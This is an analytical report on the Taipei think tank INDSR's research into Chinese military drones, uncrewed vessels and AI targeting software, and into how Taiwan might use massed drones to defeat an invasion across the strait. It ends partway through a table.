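# INDSR on China's military drones and Taiwan's response

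## INDSR and the basic concepts in its work on drones

The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) is a think tank in Taipei that studies Taiwan's defense and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since about 2021, INDSR's researchers have written regularly about unmanned systems, which are aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles with no crew aboard, controlled remotely or by their own software. They study how the PLA could use these systems against Taiwan and what Taiwan should build in response. Much of their evidence now comes from the war in Ukraine. Individual researchers sign the papers and do not all favor the same policies, so the views in a paper are its author's rather than INDSR's.

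### Status, money and the defense ministry

INDSR opened on 1 May 2018. According to On Think Tanks, a website about policy institutes, it grew out of the Office of Defense Studies, which the defense ministry had founded in 2011. INDSR calls itself "independent, nonpartisan, nonprofit" on its website, and it is legally a separate foundation.

The ministry nevertheless has most of the control over INDSR. Under the rules in INDSR's 2025 budget, *114年度預算*, the ministry selects all nine directors and all three supervisors. The board picks the chief executive, but needs the ministry's consent. In June 2026 the chairman was Shoou-Yeh Huoh, a retired general, and the chief executive was Chen-Heng Ko, according to INDSR's *Defense Security Brief* (2026).

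For 2025, INDSR budgeted for 90 staff and an income of NT$190.85 million. Government funds made up NT$180.55 million of that, or 94.6 percent, and most of the rest was payment for commissioned work. For 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense again proposed a grant of NT$180.55 million, to support the ministry's own policy and strategy work, and listed supervising INDSR's policy research among its tasks.

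An INDSR author who criticizes the ministry's drone plans is criticizing the institute's main funder, so such criticism probably deserves more attention than praise does. These ties do not show that the ministry dictates what a drone paper concludes. They also give INDSR access to officers and exercises. In 2023 it trained 8 generals and admirals and 32 field-grade officers in residence, and its researchers watched military exercises, including the annual Han Kuang drills.

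INDSR has four research divisions. They cover national security; Chinese politics, the PLA and its concepts of war; defense strategy and resources; and cyber security and simulation. Several of them produce drone papers, which partly explains why one author starts from foreign procurement programs and another from a wargame.

### Where the drone work appears

Some INDSR publications are stronger evidence than others. The biweekly report carried short commentary on recent events, so it is a good record of what a researcher thought at the time but a poor source of technical proof. In August 2023 INDSR merged it into a running commentary series, though the 2025 budget still mentions both.

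The special issues are longer, have footnotes and usually keep to one theme. Staff and outside specialists write them together. INDSR published four in 2024, with 22 articles in total. The annual technology report is a survey. Its 2024 edition had twelve chapters covering the military programs of Taiwan, China, the United States, Russia, Japan and others, which leaves little room for testing any single claim about a drone.

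The *Defense Strategy and Assessment Journal* is INDSR's academic journal, and its reviewers judge submissions anonymously. INDSR invites scholars and military officers to submit, so an article may come from outside the institute. The journal is small, with only one issue of three papers in 2024. One of those papers was on the PLA's effort to build artificial intelligence into its forces.

The English-language *Defense Security Brief* is the easiest INDSR publication for foreign readers to use, and it too publishes articles by people outside the institute. For example, the June 2026 issue opens with a revised conference speech by the German security analyst Heiko Herold.

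The War Room, INDSR's simulation team, offers a different kind of evidence in its yearly volume of results from repeated runs of wargame software. The October 2025 volume, the third, has six papers by team members and outside experts. In one, Lin Chuan-kai and Tsai Cheng-han test drones and missiles together against a warship. They left the software's built-in weapon data unchanged, partly so that others could repeat the work, but this means the result can be no better than that data.

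Public sources supply most of the evidence in all of these publications. For example, another paper in the 2025 volume describes an offline AI assistant that Hsieh Pei-Shiue built for planning wargames and supplied with 128 military texts. These were government reports such as the Pentagon's annual study of Chinese military power, studies by American and Japanese think tanks, and articles from military journals, including Chinese ones. Anyone could assemble a similar collection. A reader can therefore trace most INDSR claims to their origin, which is sometimes a company with a commercial interest in the claim. One 2022 paper on drones cites a feature article by the arms maker Raytheon for what the company's drones can do.

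### From American programs to Ukraine

INDSR's technology report for 2021 is an early example of this work, but the first concentrated effort was its special issue of March 2022, which had six papers on unmanned systems. The issue came out exactly a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, too soon for the war to shape it much. Two of the papers cover American programs, one on drones as radio relays and the other on defenses against drones. Two others cover Taiwan's own drones and their use in defending its territory.

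Taiwan had started late and still lacked a sizeable drone fleet, despite developing drones at home and buying American MQ-9B aircraft. The editors therefore thought it was urgent to get a basic capability quickly from existing technology, and they left ground and underwater vehicles for later.

The early papers were mostly about what advanced militaries were planning to buy. By 2025 the questions had become more specific. The later papers are about how a force that expects to be outnumbered should fight, which is harder to answer from public documents. The War Room volume includes Lin and Tsai's test of tactics against a ship and a paper on lessons about AI from the fighting in Ukraine. The June 2026 *Defense Security Brief* has an article on drones and Taiwan's reserve forces.

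### Terms that are easy to confuse

A *drone swarm* is a group of drones that exchange data and coordinate with one another, rather than simply a large number of drones. In the 2022 special issue, Shu Hsiao-huang compares the skill required to that of a flock of birds. Each small drone has to work out its own position and hold it relative to the others without colliding. Shu's best example is a test that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in Arizona in November 2018. Real and simulated drones worked together with little human direction while the testers jammed their communications and satellite navigation.

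An *FPV* ("first-person view") *drone* is a small, cheap drone that its pilot flies using the live picture from its camera. If a hundred pilots each fly one at the same target, the drones form a mass but not a swarm. The attacker needs a hundred trained people, and every drone depends on its own link to its pilot. A true swarm needs far fewer people, but its software has to keep working when the enemy interferes with it, which is much harder to establish from a demonstration video. The difference matters for INDSR's anti-ship study, which assumes that the drones can coordinate and resist jamming.

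A *loitering munition* is a drone that circles until it finds a target and destroys itself in striking it. An ordinary cruise missile also flies on wings and is destroyed on impact, but it heads for a target that someone has chosen before launch. If a warship keeps its radar off to avoid detection, a loitering munition built to home on radar signals can wait overhead until the crew switches the radar on.

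Lin and Tsai rate such drones as worse than anti-ship missiles at getting through a ship's defenses, and do not present them as a cheap replacement. They see the drones as useful for surprise attacks on small, weakly defended vessels, for hitting radars, and for drawing fire away from the missiles. In practice, the line between loitering munitions and cruise missiles is blurred. Russia's Shahed-type drones, which journalists often call loitering munitions, mostly fly to preset coordinates and behave more like slow, cheap cruise missiles.

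An *uncrewed surface vessel* (USV) is a boat of any size that has no crew and is used for scouting or attack. Ukraine's attack boats are only a few meters long. Chai Wen-chung describes two classes of larger US Navy vessels. The medium class, at 45 to 190 feet and about 500 tons, is planned for scouting and electronic warfare. The large class, at 200 to 300 feet and 1,000 to 2,000 tons, would carry missile launchers.

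Chai concedes that a USV is much less capable than a crewed warship. It is useful partly because it gives the enemy one more thing to find, identify and perhaps shoot at. Chai also describes an April 2021 exercise in which unmanned systems supplied the target data and a crewed destroyer hit a target 402 kilometers away. Success with the large American type is weak evidence for what a small explosive boat could do in the Taiwan Strait, and success with small boats is also weak evidence for what the large type could do.

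*Asymmetric warfare* means fighting a stronger opponent by attacking its weak points instead of matching its forces. It is probably the most misused of these terms, because people use it as a synonym for cheap weapons. Lin and Tsai, who draw here on the American research organization RAND, insist that it depends on how a force fights and not on any particular weapon. If Taiwan sent inexpensive drones one at a time against an alert destroyer, the attack would not be asymmetric, because it would meet the destroyer's strengths. Firing a costly anti-ship missile from a hidden truck at a loaded troop transport would be asymmetric despite the missile's price.

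Lin and Tsai add that drones are becoming a normal part of conventional forces as every army adopts them and invests in defenses against them. A drone that surprised its victims in one war may meet a prepared defense in the next, so armies have to keep developing new tactics to maintain the advantage.

*Deterrence by denial* means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, as Taiwan would if it could sink enough transports to stop a landing. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, such as strikes on ports or power stations on the Chinese coast. Lin and Tsai take their standard for denial from the American strategist Elbridge Colby, which is that the attacker must be unable to seize and hold key territory.

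Denial and punishment are defined separately, but writers sometimes mix them. Herold describes Taiwan's aim as denial combined with heavy losses for the invader, then argues for a deterrent that threatens losses severe enough to endanger the Communist Party's hold on power. The second idea leans toward punishment. It depends on what China's leaders fear, while denial depends more on what Taiwan's weapons can do, which can at least be tested.

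*Gray-zone activity* is pressure that stays below the threshold of open war. According to Herold, Chinese aircraft, ships and drones make hundreds of incursions a month around Taiwan, which wear down its forces and test how fast they respond. Many of the flights enter Taiwan's air defense identification zone, a wide area, distinct from its sovereign airspace, in which it monitors approaching aircraft. Taiwan sends fighters to identify the intruders but calibrates its response to avoid escalation. Weapons for sinking an invasion fleet, such as anti-ship missiles, are of little use against incursions like surveillance drone flights, so a country could be well armed for denial and still exhaust its forces in the gray zone.

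### Why the sea crossing matters

Most of INDSR's argument for drones in wartime rests on geography. To occupy Taiwan, the PLA has to carry a large army across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, land it against resistance and then keep it supplied. Lin and Tsai say the invader's ships are most vulnerable during the crossing. Soldiers and tanks aboard a transport can do almost nothing to defend themselves, and sinking one ship removes a whole unit before it has fired a shot. Units that get ashore can spread out, take cover and fight back.

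Taiwan therefore does not have to defeat the whole PLA. Lin and Tsai cite Jack Keane, a retired American general, who put the necessary damage at 15 to 20 percent of the invader's critical forces and thought that unmanned systems could inflict it. The figure is one general's judgment, which Lin and Tsai took from a news report. They do not derive it or say which ships or units it covers. This matters because losing a fifth of the specialized landing ships would surely hurt the invader more than losing a fifth of all vessels.

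Chinese writers seem to see the problem too. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Naval and Merchant Ships* published a fictional account of an invasion, which Hsieh used as test material for the AI assistant. The PLA first spends 24 hours destroying Taiwan's ability to fight at sea and in the air. The landings begin only on the second day after the start of the war. The main force, built around three group armies, heads for northern Taiwan while a second force feints farther south. Hsieh suspects the account had a propaganda purpose, so its timetable is no guide to real plans. The sequence is more informative, because the transports sail only after the PLA has dealt with the weapons that could sink them.

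The whole argument therefore depends first on survival. Drones and missiles cannot exploit a fleet's exposure at sea if the opening bombardment destroys them in their warehouses or if their operators can no longer find the fleet.

Some outside evidence supports the view that a crossing can fail. In 2024 Eric Heginbotham and Matthew Cancian, two researchers from an American wargaming project on a Chinese invasion, demonstrated their game at INDSR. They had played it 24 times, and in most rounds the United States, Taiwan and Japan together defeated the landing, but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. A coalition won those rounds using every kind of weapon, so we cannot infer from them how well Taiwan could defend itself with drones alone.

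China might also not cross the strait at first, or at all. Herold thinks China is more likely to escalate in stages, perhaps starting with a blockade of individual ports or an attack on an outlying island, than to launch a sudden full-scale invasion. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel by sea and grows only about 30 percent of its food. A blockading fleet can stay at a distance with its air defenses intact and no vulnerable troops aboard, so it would be a much less suitable target for a drone force designed to hit crowded transports in the strait.

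## What INDSR says China's drones, uncrewed vessels and targeting software can do

INDSR's researchers expect China's larger drones to be used mainly for finding targets. The PLA's ability to find Taiwan's missiles and drones would partly determine how many survive an opening bombardment. Among China's uncrewed systems, the researchers have written most about aircraft, less about underwater vessels and very little about boats. Since 2025 they have paid more attention to the software that would connect these systems to weapons.

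### Reconnaissance and strike drones

INDSR has warned about China's uncrewed vehicles since at least early 2021, when Central News Agency's *China's unmanned vehicles a growing regional threat* (2021) reported on a paper by the INDSR researcher Hsu Chih-hsiang. Citing Chinese media, Hsu wrote that the PLA was using more drones and ground robots. Later that year, in *共軍無人載具發展*, written for INDSR's annual technology report, Shu Hsiao-huang and Hsu Chih-hsiang (2021) covered almost every uncrewed vehicle that Chinese firms had shown in public, from the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, to the CH-817, an 850-gram attack drone. They wrote that the WZ-8, a supersonic reconnaissance drone, could fly at up to 4,000 kilometers an hour and had enough range to reach Guam.

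Shu was more careful a year later in *中共無人機偵打支援能力評估* (December 2022), pointing out that outsiders could not tell whether the WZ-8 had a rocket engine or a ramjet, and that a rocket would rule out long flights. Shu also warned that Chinese companies usually bring drones to the Zhuhai air show to sell them abroad, so an exhibit may never have entered PLA service. The 2021 chapter is therefore best read as a record of what China was displaying at the time.

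Shu's assessment is firmer on the drones that had appeared near Taiwan. Some had crossed the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the strait.

| Drone | Published performance | Flights reported by Shu |
|---|---|---|
| BZK-005 | 40 hours in the air, cruising at 130–180 km/h | Frequent flights over the East China Sea and near the Taiwan Strait |
| TB-001 | Range of 6,000 km; can carry weapons | First crossed the median line on 10 September 2022 |
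| BZK-007 | 16 hours in the air | First appeared southwest of Taiwan in September 2022 |
| KVD-001 | 10 hours in the air; combat radius of 200 km | Appeared southwest of Taiwan on 12 September 2022 |

These gray-zone flights show that the drones can reach Taiwan and stay nearby for hours, but very little about how they would fare in a war, because Taiwan is not shooting at them. A BZK-005 is about as fast as a light propeller plane. Shu and Hsu wrote in 2021 that ground troops with reasonable air defenses could shoot down the armed drones that China exports.

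Shu treats the small drones that flew over Taiwanese guard posts on Kinmen, an island close to the Chinese coast, as a separate problem. They probably belonged to Chinese hobbyists, who filmed the bewildered soldiers and put the footage online to humiliate them. The flights stopped once Taiwan's troops began using jamming guns. The flights were a propaganda success for China, but they also gave Taiwan a relatively harmless warning of how exposed its power stations and fuel depots might be.

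Shu expects the PLA to open a war with missile strikes on airfields, radars, air defenses and ports. But Shu estimates that China's missile force has only about a thousand suitable missiles, and it would want to keep some in reserve in case foreign forces intervened. Missiles are also poorly suited to hitting a small launcher that keeps moving. An armed drone could search for the launcher and drop a cheaper guided bomb on it. Other drones would circle over places the missiles had already struck, so that the PLA did not waste more missiles on wrecked targets.

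A drone slow enough to search an area for hours is also fairly easy to shoot down, so hunting Taiwan's mobile launchers with drones would work best after the missiles had destroyed most of Taiwan's air defenses. The launchers might then face the most danger on the second or third day rather than in the first hour.

Shu gives one good example of a drone helping another weapon hit a target. In a March 2021 exercise, PLA troops launched a KVD-001 drone from a truck. The drone found and tracked a target and sent the data to a command post, and a helicopter then attacked under the drone's guidance. Chinese media call this "A shoots, B guides". The target did not fight back, but the exercise required the drone, helicopter and command post to share data in time for an attack.

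Shu also expects China to convert old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones and use them as decoys. The drones fly about as high and as fast as crewed fighters, so Taiwan's radar operators could not tell them apart. Taiwan would have to fire a scarce missile or send up a fighter each time.

Later evidence makes this more plausible. Aita Moriki (2026), in *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower*, found obsolete fighters parked among modern ones at bases along the strait. This mix is unusual because air forces normally keep one type of aircraft at a forward base to simplify repairs, supplies and training. In the Japanese version, *衛星画像解析にみる中国の航空戦力運用構想*, Aita looks for the inland sites that may have supplied the old fighters and considers the deployment in light of the conversion of retired aircraft into drones. Satellite images cannot show whether the old fighters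 have been converted.

INDSR has resumed publishing its biweekly report, *國防安全雙週報* (2026). In a June 2026 article there, Wang Hsiu-wen assessed the PLA's progress in AI and unmanned technology, drawing on that year's Beijing military expo and other sources. Shu's warning about Zhuhai applies to any such exhibition.

### Underwater vessels, and a gap on the surface

INDSR has apparently published little on the PLA's uncrewed surface vessels. The 2022 special issue by Shu, Chai and colleagues includes one paper on such vessels, but it is about the US Navy. The gap is odd because uncrewed Chinese attack boats could threaten Taiwan's harbors and warships much as Ukraine's have threatened Russia's.

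Chai Wen-chung's *中共海軍水下戰力的發展與影響* lists at least seven types or families of Chinese underwater drone. China started later than the United States, and Chai thinks it hides military projects among the civilian research of universities and state companies. Most of the drones are officially for measuring the ocean or mapping the seabed, but their owners could easily adapt them for military work. The most heavily armed design, an extra-large drone with four torpedo tubes, was still in development, and Chai's source for it is news coverage of a 2023 naval exhibition.

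Underwater gliders such as the Sea-Wing record temperature, salt content and depth. In the June 2026 issue of INDSR's *Defense Security Brief*, Lin Chau-luen, a retired rear admiral who now works at INDSR, explains that the PLA can use these measurements to calculate how sound travels through a stretch of sea. It can then work out where its own submarines could hide and where it could best listen for others. Another glider, the Sea-Dolphin, can reportedly detect and identify submarines by itself.

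Lin also suggests that groups of underwater drones guided by AI could one day carry explosives and either act as moving minefields or attack transport ships. In a footnote, Lin says the account of how China might use these vessels draws on nearly 34 years of naval service and research on anti-submarine warfare. The minefield is more plausible, because underwater gliders move by changing their buoyancy, usually at about one knot or less, and could not chase a ship. Attacking moving transports would take faster vehicles with much more power.

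Lo Chia-hsiang and Chen Yu-cheng (2026) made a stronger claim in a Taiwanese navy journal the same month. In *從「新質戰鬥力」檢視共軍水下作戰能力進程*, they write that China's underwater drones have already moved from technical trials to operational deployment. This fits Lin's account of gliders that collect data, but it would be a mistake to extend the claim to the armed swarms, which Lin still places in the future.

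### Swarms and the value of numbers

In November 2025, Tang Ming-hua (2025), in *國防安全雙週報*, predicted what a typical future attack would look like. A large aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, would act as a "hive", staying at a safe distance and releasing hundreds or thousands of cheap drones. Some would scout, some would jam the enemy's electronics, and some would destroy themselves striking targets. The defenders would face more threats, of more kinds, than they could handle. Tang describes this as the general direction of warfare and does not attribute it to a particular PLA plan.

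China has an aircraft of roughly this sort, the Jiu Tian, which can release 100 small drones or loitering munitions, according to StrategyPage's *Chinese Drone Mothership Aircraft* (2026). StrategyPage, a military news site, gives no test results for this figure. Even if the figure is right, an attack by a thousand drones would take ten such aircraft. The arrangement Tang describes also involves a trade-off, because the farther away the hive stays, the more fuel or battery each small drone needs and the more it costs.

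The PLA could also launch drones from the ground. Shu and Hsu described a Chinese video from October 2020 in which a truck with 48 launch tubes fired small loitering munitions, probably nine-kilogram CH-901s, which formed a group and made a simulated attack. They thought China could put similar launchers on ships, which would bring Taiwan within the munitions' range.

In March 2026 an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper, cited Lanchester's square law as a reason to favor large numbers of units. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out this formula for combat during the First World War. Suppose that side A has A units, side B has B units, and every unit destroys enemies at the same rate, k. Side A then loses units at the rate kB, and side B loses them at the rate kA. Dividing one rate by the other cancels k, and it follows that A² − B² stays the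 same throughout the fight.

If 200 units fight 100 equally effective ones, the difference between the squares is 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000. When the smaller side has lost all its units, the larger side still has the square root of 30,000, or about 173, so it has lost about 27. Doubling the number of units therefore quadruples a side's strength, and each unit on the smaller side would have to be four times as effective to hold out against twice as many opponents.

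The law only works if every unit can attack any enemy unit from the start and switches to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed. Otherwise, the attacker can lose almost all the benefit of having 200 drones. If jamming keeps 120 of them out of the fight, the remaining 80 face 100 defenders, and the defenders win with 60 left. If the drones instead arrive from different distances in four groups of 50, the defenders fall from 100 to about 87, then to 71, then to 50 and finally to zero, but all 200 drones are destroyed too.

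Loitering munitions fit the law even less well, because one that has hit its target cannot attack a second. A destroyer and a small drone are not equal units either. The law is a good reason to try to use all of one's forces at once, but it cannot be used to determine whether the PLA can do that against an enemy that is jamming its links.

The best outside evidence on this last question comes from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force. In April 2025 it found no public evidence that the PLA's swarm prototypes were fully operational in line units, the ordinary units that would do the fighting. The later reports about the Jiu Tian and the underwater gliders do not change this, since neither shows a working swarm in such a unit. The PLA is secretive, so it may be further ahead than public sources show. It can probably launch many drones at once already, but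 it is much less certain whether they could coordinate under heavy jamming.

### From a kill chain to a kill web

To hit a ship, a force has to find it, decide to attack it and fire something that can reach it. In a kill chain, a specific sensor reports the target to a specific headquarters, which orders a specific weapon to fire, so the attack fails if the enemy breaks any link.

A kill web, as Tang describes it, has many sensors, decision-makers and weapons that can stand in for one another. For example, if a drone spots a transport and is then shot down, a satellite or a fishing boat can take over the tracking. If the first headquarters then loses its communications, another can replace it. If the nearest missile battery has also run out of missiles, the second headquarters can assign an aircraft instead, so the attack still goes ahead despite three broken links.

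Tang's real examples come from Ukraine, where ground scouts, long-endurance drones and commercial satellite links have fed the same target coordinates to rocket launchers and FPV drones. Tang says this cuts the time from detection to strike to seconds or tens of seconds. Tu Chang-ching of Taiwan's National Defense University, who wrote about the same war in INDSR's October 2025 volume of wargame studies, puts it at a few minutes. A pilot whose FPV drone is already over a tank may need only seconds, but a few minutes seems the safer estimate for an attack that goes through a headquarters. A moving ship could travel a kilometer or more in a few minutes.

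Adding connections also adds ways for a web to fail. Tang lists overloaded staff, crowded communications links, jamming and cyberattacks. A web has spare sensors and weapons, but if they all depend on the same few data links, jamming those links could disable much of the web at once.

Tang's evidence that China is building such a web is rather thin. Tang writes that the PLA wants to combine AI-driven drones with satellites, electronic warfare and anti-ship weapons to leave its enemy less time to decide. The PLA calls this *intelligentized warfare*, meaning warfare in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. Tang's source is a 2021 study, subtitled *A Preliminary Analysis*, by Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan of CNA, an American research organization. The study is reasonable evidence of what Chinese officers said they wanted in 2021, but it cannot show what the PLA had built by 2025,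 when Tang cited it.

### How much control people keep

Tang expects commanders to hand more of the work to software, and distinguishes three levels of human control. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. With a human *on the loop*, it finds and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, it chooses and attacks targets without further human involvement once someone has switched it on. Tang thinks armed forces are moving from the first level toward the second.

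Tang matches these levels to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, and says the match is Tang's own. The match is broadly right but too simple, because the directive does not use the three "loop" labels. It has two main classes, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and it treats human-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. Tang also says that a person controls every step in a semi-autonomous system, which is stricter than the directive. The directive allows such a weapon to find, track and prioritize targets and even time its own shot, provided that an operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets.

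Because of this last detail, a swarm would probably still count as semi-autonomous even if no person assigned any drone to a particular ship. For example, an operator could select a group of six landing ships and let the drones determine which drone attacks which ship.

The directive binds only the American military, and Tang cites no comparable Chinese rule, so the three levels describe what the PLA could do rather than what it has decided to do. If a web really did act within seconds, a person supervising a hundred drones would have very little chance of noticing a mistake and stopping it.

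### Matching weapons to targets

In the same issue of the biweekly report, Lin Chau-luen explains how software could choose a weapon. Lin is writing about Taiwan's command systems, but the PLA would have to solve the same problem.

The first component is an *ontology*, a formal description of the things on a battlefield and how they relate to each other. It might record which missile a battery has and that missile's range. When a report of an enemy position comes in, the software uses the range and the distance from the battery to calculate whether the battery can attack. The arithmetic is simple, but the software is useful because it can do it for hundreds of units at once.

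The second is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model looks up records before it answers. A commander might ask which nearby units could deal with enemy armor. The software searches the database for units' positions, weapons and readiness, and adds the results to the question. The model might then name an anti-tank platoon and an artillery battalion. The software can show which records it used, so a staff officer can check them.

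Lin warns that many bad answers come from the search rather than the language model. If the software fetches the wrong records, the model can write a clear and sensible answer about the wrong unit. Suppose a battery has a range of 40 kilometers and the latest record the software finds puts a ship 38 kilometers away. If the ship has since moved to 45 kilometers, the advice is useless even though the calculation is correct. Lin thinks such failures could lead to serious command mistakes, and worries that the system might reveal secrets to people without clearance. Much of Lin's support for the method's accuracy comes from a 2025 master's thesis on conversational AI, in which no enemy was trying to hide things from the database or feed it false reports.

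Citing outside research, Tu's paper on AI and modern warfare reports that the PLA and Chinese arms companies have probably built intelligence software on foreign and Chinese language models, including those of Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Chinese researchers have used DeepSeek to generate 10,000 battle scenarios in as little as a minute. Tu also describes a command system for amphibious operations, code-named "Sword", that China is developing with Russia. It is meant to link headquarters with assault vehicles, so it is more directly relevant to a crossing of the strait than most of the other projects.

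Some of Tu's conclusions go further than the evidence. In December 2024 a state-owned Chinese defense institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources. Tu takes this as a sign that such models can already support every stage of intelligence work, but an institute can apply for a patent without having a working system.

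Tu used the AI service Perplexity to help prepare the paper's summary tables, and the main text contains mistakes. It dates DeepSeek's R1 model to 2005 instead of 2025, and it describes AI command systems of the PLA's Strategic Support Force without mentioning that China dissolved that force in April 2024. The paper's claims about particular systems and dates are therefore worth checking against Tu's sources.

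The uses of DeepSeek that Tu traces to specific Chinese organizations are away from the battlefield. A PLA hospital approved it to suggest treatments to doctors, and a mobilization office in Nanjing published a manual on using it to draw up evacuation plans. Tu expects that the PLA may later use it to command operations. That is plausible given how quickly these models have improved, but a targeting system would also need the current positions of forces that are moving, hiding and jamming its sensors, which a better language model does not provide.

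## How INDSR researchers say Taiwan should build and use drones

INDSR's researchers want Taiwan to build drones in large numbers, and they take most of their case from Ukraine. Tang Ming-hua's article of November 2025 has the fullest version. Put as a series of steps, the argument is:

1. A cheap drone costs less than the weapon that stops it.
2. A side that can replace its lost drones can keep attacking until the other side runs short of money or ammunition.
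3. An invader has to bring its army across the Taiwan Strait in ships, which drones can attack.
4. Massed drones can therefore help to make an invasion fail.

### Are drones cheaper than the weapons that stop them?

Tang cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that a Russian Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000. Modern air-defense missiles often cost several times as much, and some dozens of times. Tang's other example is Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets. Its interceptors cost about $40,000 to $100,000 each, while Hamas's rockets cost $800 to $2,000, so an interceptor costs 20 to 125 times as much as a rocket.

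These ratios are for rockets and don't apply to drones. The same interceptor would cost 0.8 to 5 times as much as a Shahed, so it might even be cheaper than the drone. A Patriot missile, at roughly $4 million, would cost 80 to 200 times as much. The drone's cost advantage depends heavily on what the defender has to fire. Comparing these costs also leaves out the value of whatever the drone was about to hit, and it is worth $4 million to a navy to save a loaded troop transport.

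Tang also claims that the defender's total costs grow faster than the number of attacks if drones stay much cheaper than interceptors and attacks are frequent. A fixed cost ratio can't produce this result. If every interception costs $100,000, 100 cost $10 million and 200 cost $20 million, however cheap the drones are.

The defender's costs rise faster than the number of drones only if later interceptions are more expensive. Tang mentions used-up ammunition, slow resupply and heavier maintenance, any of which could make them so. Suppose a defender has only 100 interceptors at $100,000 each and must then use missiles that cost $1 million each. Stopping the first 100 drones costs $10 million, and stopping the next 100 costs $100 million. Doubling the number of drones therefore raises the defender's total cost 11-fold, to $110 million.

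Emptying Chinese warships' missile launchers probably matters more for Taiwan than making China pay for the missiles. China can afford to buy more, but a warship carries a fixed number and can't easily reload during a crossing. Cheap drones could use up those missiles before Taiwan's anti-ship missiles arrive, so Lin and Tsai simulated different orders of attack.

Defense is getting cheaper too. Ukraine shoots down Shaheds with guns and with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, and it sends others off course by jamming their navigation. Even three interceptor drones cost less than one Shahed. Tang wants Taiwan to use the same kinds of defense. But the PLA can also put guns, jammers and interceptor drones on its ships, so Taiwan can't assume its drones will face only expensive missiles.

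The low cost of drones favors whichever side is attacking, and at the start of a war that would be China. Tang thinks cheap drones are weakening deterrence by denial in general. A defender that can't afford to keep intercepting them may turn to threats of retaliation or to striking first. Tang still advises Taiwan to use drones for denial, which is consistent with this view only because the roles change at sea. Taiwan has to defend itself during the bombardment, but once the invasion fleet sails, the PLA has ships to protect and Taiwan can attack them with cheap drones.

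### How far Ukraine's experience applies

Taiwan would find it harder than Ukraine to replace lost drones. China has the larger drone industry, which includes DJI, the world's biggest maker of small drones. Ukraine imports parts over land borders with friendly countries, while China could blockade Taiwan. If both sides kept losing drones for months, China would be more likely to outlast Taiwan.

Taiwan's prospects are better if the decisive fighting lasts days or weeks, because drones already in storage would matter more than factory output. But stored drones go out of date. Both sides in Ukraine keep changing their drones' radios and software to get around new jamming, so Taiwan would have to keep updating its stock or accept that part of it may not work.

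The distances also differ. Most FPV drones in Ukraine hit targets within about 20 kilometers, less than a sixth of the Taiwan Strait's width at its narrowest point. A transport moving at 15 knots would cover the last 15 kilometers to the beach in about half an hour. FPV crews would have more time once the ships stopped to unload, but they could not reach a fleet in the middle of the strait.

Ukraine's uncrewed boats are a more useful precedent for open water. They have traveled hundreds of kilometers across the Black Sea, and in February 2024 they sank a large Russian landing ship, the Caesar Kunikov. The ship lacked the escort that the PLA would presumably give an invasion fleet, so the sinking is good evidence of the boats' range and hitting power but weaker evidence that they could get past escorting warships.

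Some of the best-known drone successes came against poor defenses, and Chinese destroyers are much better protected. Tang points to the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian radars, artillery and armor. In INDSR's March 2022 special issue, Chen Po-hung writes that Armenia's troops were exposed because they lacked layered air defenses.

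In *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, Hanacek and Richards begin their case for learning from Ukraine with Operation Spiderweb, the drone attack on five Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. They write that hundreds of drones took part and that Russia lost over a third of its nuclear-capable bombers. Those numbers are probably too high. Ukraine itself reported using 117 drones, and American officials estimated that the attack hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10 of them.

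Tang treats raids like this one largely as a danger to Taiwan. The attackers hide drones in ordinary cargo, assemble them inside the target country and launch them close to their targets, so defenses facing the border do little to stop them. Chinese agents might try the same against Taiwanese air bases. Guarding parked aircraft may therefore be more urgent for Taiwan than carrying out similar raids.

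Outside experts disagree about what this means for Taiwan. In *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China* (Focus Taiwan, September 2026), an Australian security expert argues that drones probably won't fundamentally change the military balance across the strait. Roy (2026) also warns, in *How useful are the Ukraine and Iran wars to Taiwan's defence strategy?*, that Taiwan may find it hard to apply the lessons of those wars under local conditions.

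*Hellscape for Taiwan*, a February 2026 report, argues, by contrast, that drones can do a great deal to stop an invasion. The title recalls a 2024 remark by Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific. He wanted to fill the strait with unmanned systems to hold up an invasion for about a month while other forces prepared. In *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict*, Blanchard (2026) reports that an American diplomat used a similar image in July 2026.

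The two sides disagree less than they seem to. China could remain much stronger than Taiwan and still lose so many transports that a landing failed. But we can't tell from the war in Ukraine whether enough of Taiwan's drones would survive the Chinese bombardment and get past the ships' defenses to cause such losses.

### Tang's plan for a denial force

Tang thinks that large numbers of drones amount to a denial force only if Taiwan combines six elements:

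- **Numbers and dispersal.** Taiwan should build drones it can afford to lose, spread them widely and use them in mass against landing ships, major warships and radar aircraft.
- **Layers.** Different weapons should cover different distances from the shore, and cheap ones should force the PLA to use up expensive ones.
- **A resilient network.** Taiwan should build a kill web of its own, linked partly by satellites in low orbit.
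- **Secure supply.** Taiwan should make the key parts itself, find several sources for the rest and use modular designs, so that factories can swap components.
- **Jamming and early disruption.** Drones should jam enemy radars and radios, and should track and harass an invasion force before it reaches Taiwan.
- **A society that keeps working.** Power, communications and civilian help all have to continue under attack.

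The layers are the most concrete part of the plan. They also answer much of the objection about distance, because Tang doesn't expect FPV drones to fight in the middle of the strait.

| Place | Weapons | Task |
|---|---|---|
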